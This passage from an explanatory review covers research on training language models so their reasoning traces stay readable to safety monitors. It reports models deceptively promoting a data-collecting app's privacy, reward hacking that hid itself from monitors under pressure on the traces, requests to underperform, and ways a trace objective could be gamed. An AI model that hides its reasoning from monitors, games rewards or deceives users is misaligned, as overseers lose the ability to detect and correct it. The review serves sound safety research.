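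Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors read part of each trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, rose by 3 to 11 points. The weaker monitor's accuracy on one set, for example, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. Unsafe responses became less common on two sets and stayed about as common on the third.

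They then checked whether the reasoning had more effect on the answer. Using the method from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, they sampled many continuations from successive points in a trace. They counted a stretch of about eight sentences as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points.

On a set of ethical judgements, the share of gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one consequential stretch rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue. The uncertainty intervals for both changes include zero. The traces also became about twice as long, so consequential stretches made up a smaller share of the text. These results are from step 50, a checkpoint Anwar and colleagues chose after seeing that further training made the traces longer still. By step 100, the traces averaged more than 100 sentences, up from about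 33 originally.

### Training models to disclose influences

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, take a more direct approach and train models to explain how something in the prompt affected their answer. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair are identical, except that one adds further evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or an incentive to deceive. They trained three models in three ways:

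- **Supervised training:** A copy of the model receives private instructions to explain the influence. The model then learns to reproduce the copy's responses without seeing those instructions.
- **Self-distillation:** The model writes its own traces, and the copy with the private instructions supplies target probabilities for each token.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A judge model checks the answer and the trace separately. A response earns 4 points if the answer follows the influence and the trace says so, loses 2 if only one of these is true, and earns nothing if neither is.

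Three other models served as monitors in the tests. To score them, Fu and colleagues examined OpenAI's correction for answers a model would have given anyway. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 60 of every 100 hinted answers. Suppose the hint caused 75 of the 100 and the model would have given the other 25 without it. If all 60 flags are on answers the hint caused, the monitor catches 80% of those answers. If 25 of the flags are on the other answers, it catches only 35 of the 75, or 47%.

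Fu and colleagues cannot tell from the data which is true, so they report a score for each extreme. The table gives the change in the more cautious score (on a 0 to 100 scale) as a range across the three monitors.

| Model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +6.9 to +8.7 | +2.9 to +13.7 | +3.4 to +7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.0 to +6.0 | +0.1 to +6.1 | +1.7 to +4.1 |
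| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | +4.6 to +14.0 | +5.8 to +25.1 | −0.2 to +9.3 |

The cautious score rose in 26 of the 27 combinations, and the optimistic one rose in all 27. The three methods had different training budgets, so the table does not show which is best. Averages also hide sizeable declines on some tasks. For example, on logic questions with a suggested answer, self-distillation raised Qwen3.5-4B's optimistic score by 12.5 points but lowered its cautious score by 6.2.

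The gains carried over to datasets and monitors that Fu and colleagues had not used in training, so it is unlikely that the models had merely learned to score well with one monitor. However, the tests covered the same four kinds of influence as the training. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models would reveal habits that come from their weights, or whether they would disclose an influence when told to hide it.

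When a prompt encourages deception, the reinforcement learning reward gives 4 points to an openly deceptive response and none to an honest one. In one test, the prompt pressed Qwen3.5-9B to advertise a data-collecting app as good for privacy. The original model wrote in its trace that it must refuse to deceive, but its answer promoted the app's privacy anyway. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "This instruction overrides the ethical implications of the deception" in its trace and gave much the same answer. All three monitors now flagged the trace every time. That helps monitoring, but a developer would also want to check whether such training makes deception more common.

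### Whether to reward traces at all

Many researchers advise against any such pressure. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train on a model's final output but never on how the model reached it or on the technique used to inspect that process, because doing so teaches the model to defeat the inspection. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

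The small Google run that Cheng quotes shows why. Under direct pressure on the model's thoughts, hacking-related words in the traces fell by 61% in relative terms, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

OpenAI argues that when training does not grade the trace, a model learns that it can think there without being punished for "thought crimes". The company kept its policy of not grading traces after it accidentally did so. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it still expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less informative.

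*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways that training can affect traces even when only outputs are rewarded. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. And because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking trace can make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, but concedes that this partly selects for misbehaviour that the measures cannot detect.

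In a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reply that their objective "requires no labels or monitor" and so avoids training against the monitor. This answers the most serious part of the objection. No grader marks any thought as bad, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out, and a trace that openly plans to deny a defect earns as much as an honest one. But training still puts pressure on the trace, because the model's own output probabilities are now used to score it.

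Anwar and colleagues checked for a likely side effect, that the model would become better at shaping its trace on request. After adjusting for length, they found that the original gpt-oss-120b followed instructions about its trace 3.2% of the time, the compressed version 6.1%, and the version after the new stage 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on the budget. Compression seems to have increased the model's control, and the new stage did not clearly change it. They have not yet tested whether the gains persist after further training, including training that rewards evading a monitor.

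### Early answers and unused text

A model could score well under this objective just by stating its answer. Suppose we replace the vague trace C with the single word "Yes", after which the model answers yes 99% of the time. That trace scores 0.40, while trace A, which also gives the evidence, now scores 0.36. The constraint does not prevent this, because the original model would also answer yes after such a trace. The formula considers only the complete trace, not when the answer appears in it, so a model could state its verdict in the first sentence and fill the rest with anything.

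The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether this happens. Anwar and colleagues print ten traces from the repaired support model, and all ten end with some version of "Final answer: yes". The original model's traces often stated the answer too, but not in this form. The repaired model's ten traces also cite the internal evidence of the defect, so the model still gave reasons for its answer.

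The other results fit both possibilities. The safety monitors' predictions improved at almost every point in the trace, which could mean that the model gave its reasons earlier or that it gave its verdict earlier. The test for consequential stretches would also count a stretch that only stated the verdict. Deleting explicit answers before scoring the traces, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured sufficiency, would help show which happened. An early verdict is still useful to a monitor that only needs to predict an action, but it does not reveal the reason for the action.

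Adding informative text that the model does not use would not raise the reward, because such text leaves the probability of the output unchanged. If a trace repeats a professor's hint but the model takes the answer straight from the prompt, the repetition adds no reward, even though it would help a monitor in a hint test. However, the reward does not discourage unused text, because it has no penalty for length. This may partly explain why the traces on ethical judgements grew so long.

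For the same reason, the method may do little for a model whose traces are already vestigial. If the model ignores its traces, any given output is equally likely whichever trace precedes it. All the rewards are therefore zero, so training has nothing to reinforce, as on the prompts that *RAGEN-2* filters out. The constraint may even make the model less likely to start using its traces, because it penalises changes in how outputs depend on them.

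The loan model does follow its traces, but it would get almost no signal either. For any given Canadian applicant, nearly every trace leads to approval, so swapping one trace for another hardly changes the recommendation, and a trace that mentioned nationality would get no extra reward. Anwar and colleagues make a similar point with a toy model. If every response cheats, a trace carries no information about whether a response cheats. Their programming model cheated in 86% of its responses, which left some variation for the training to use.
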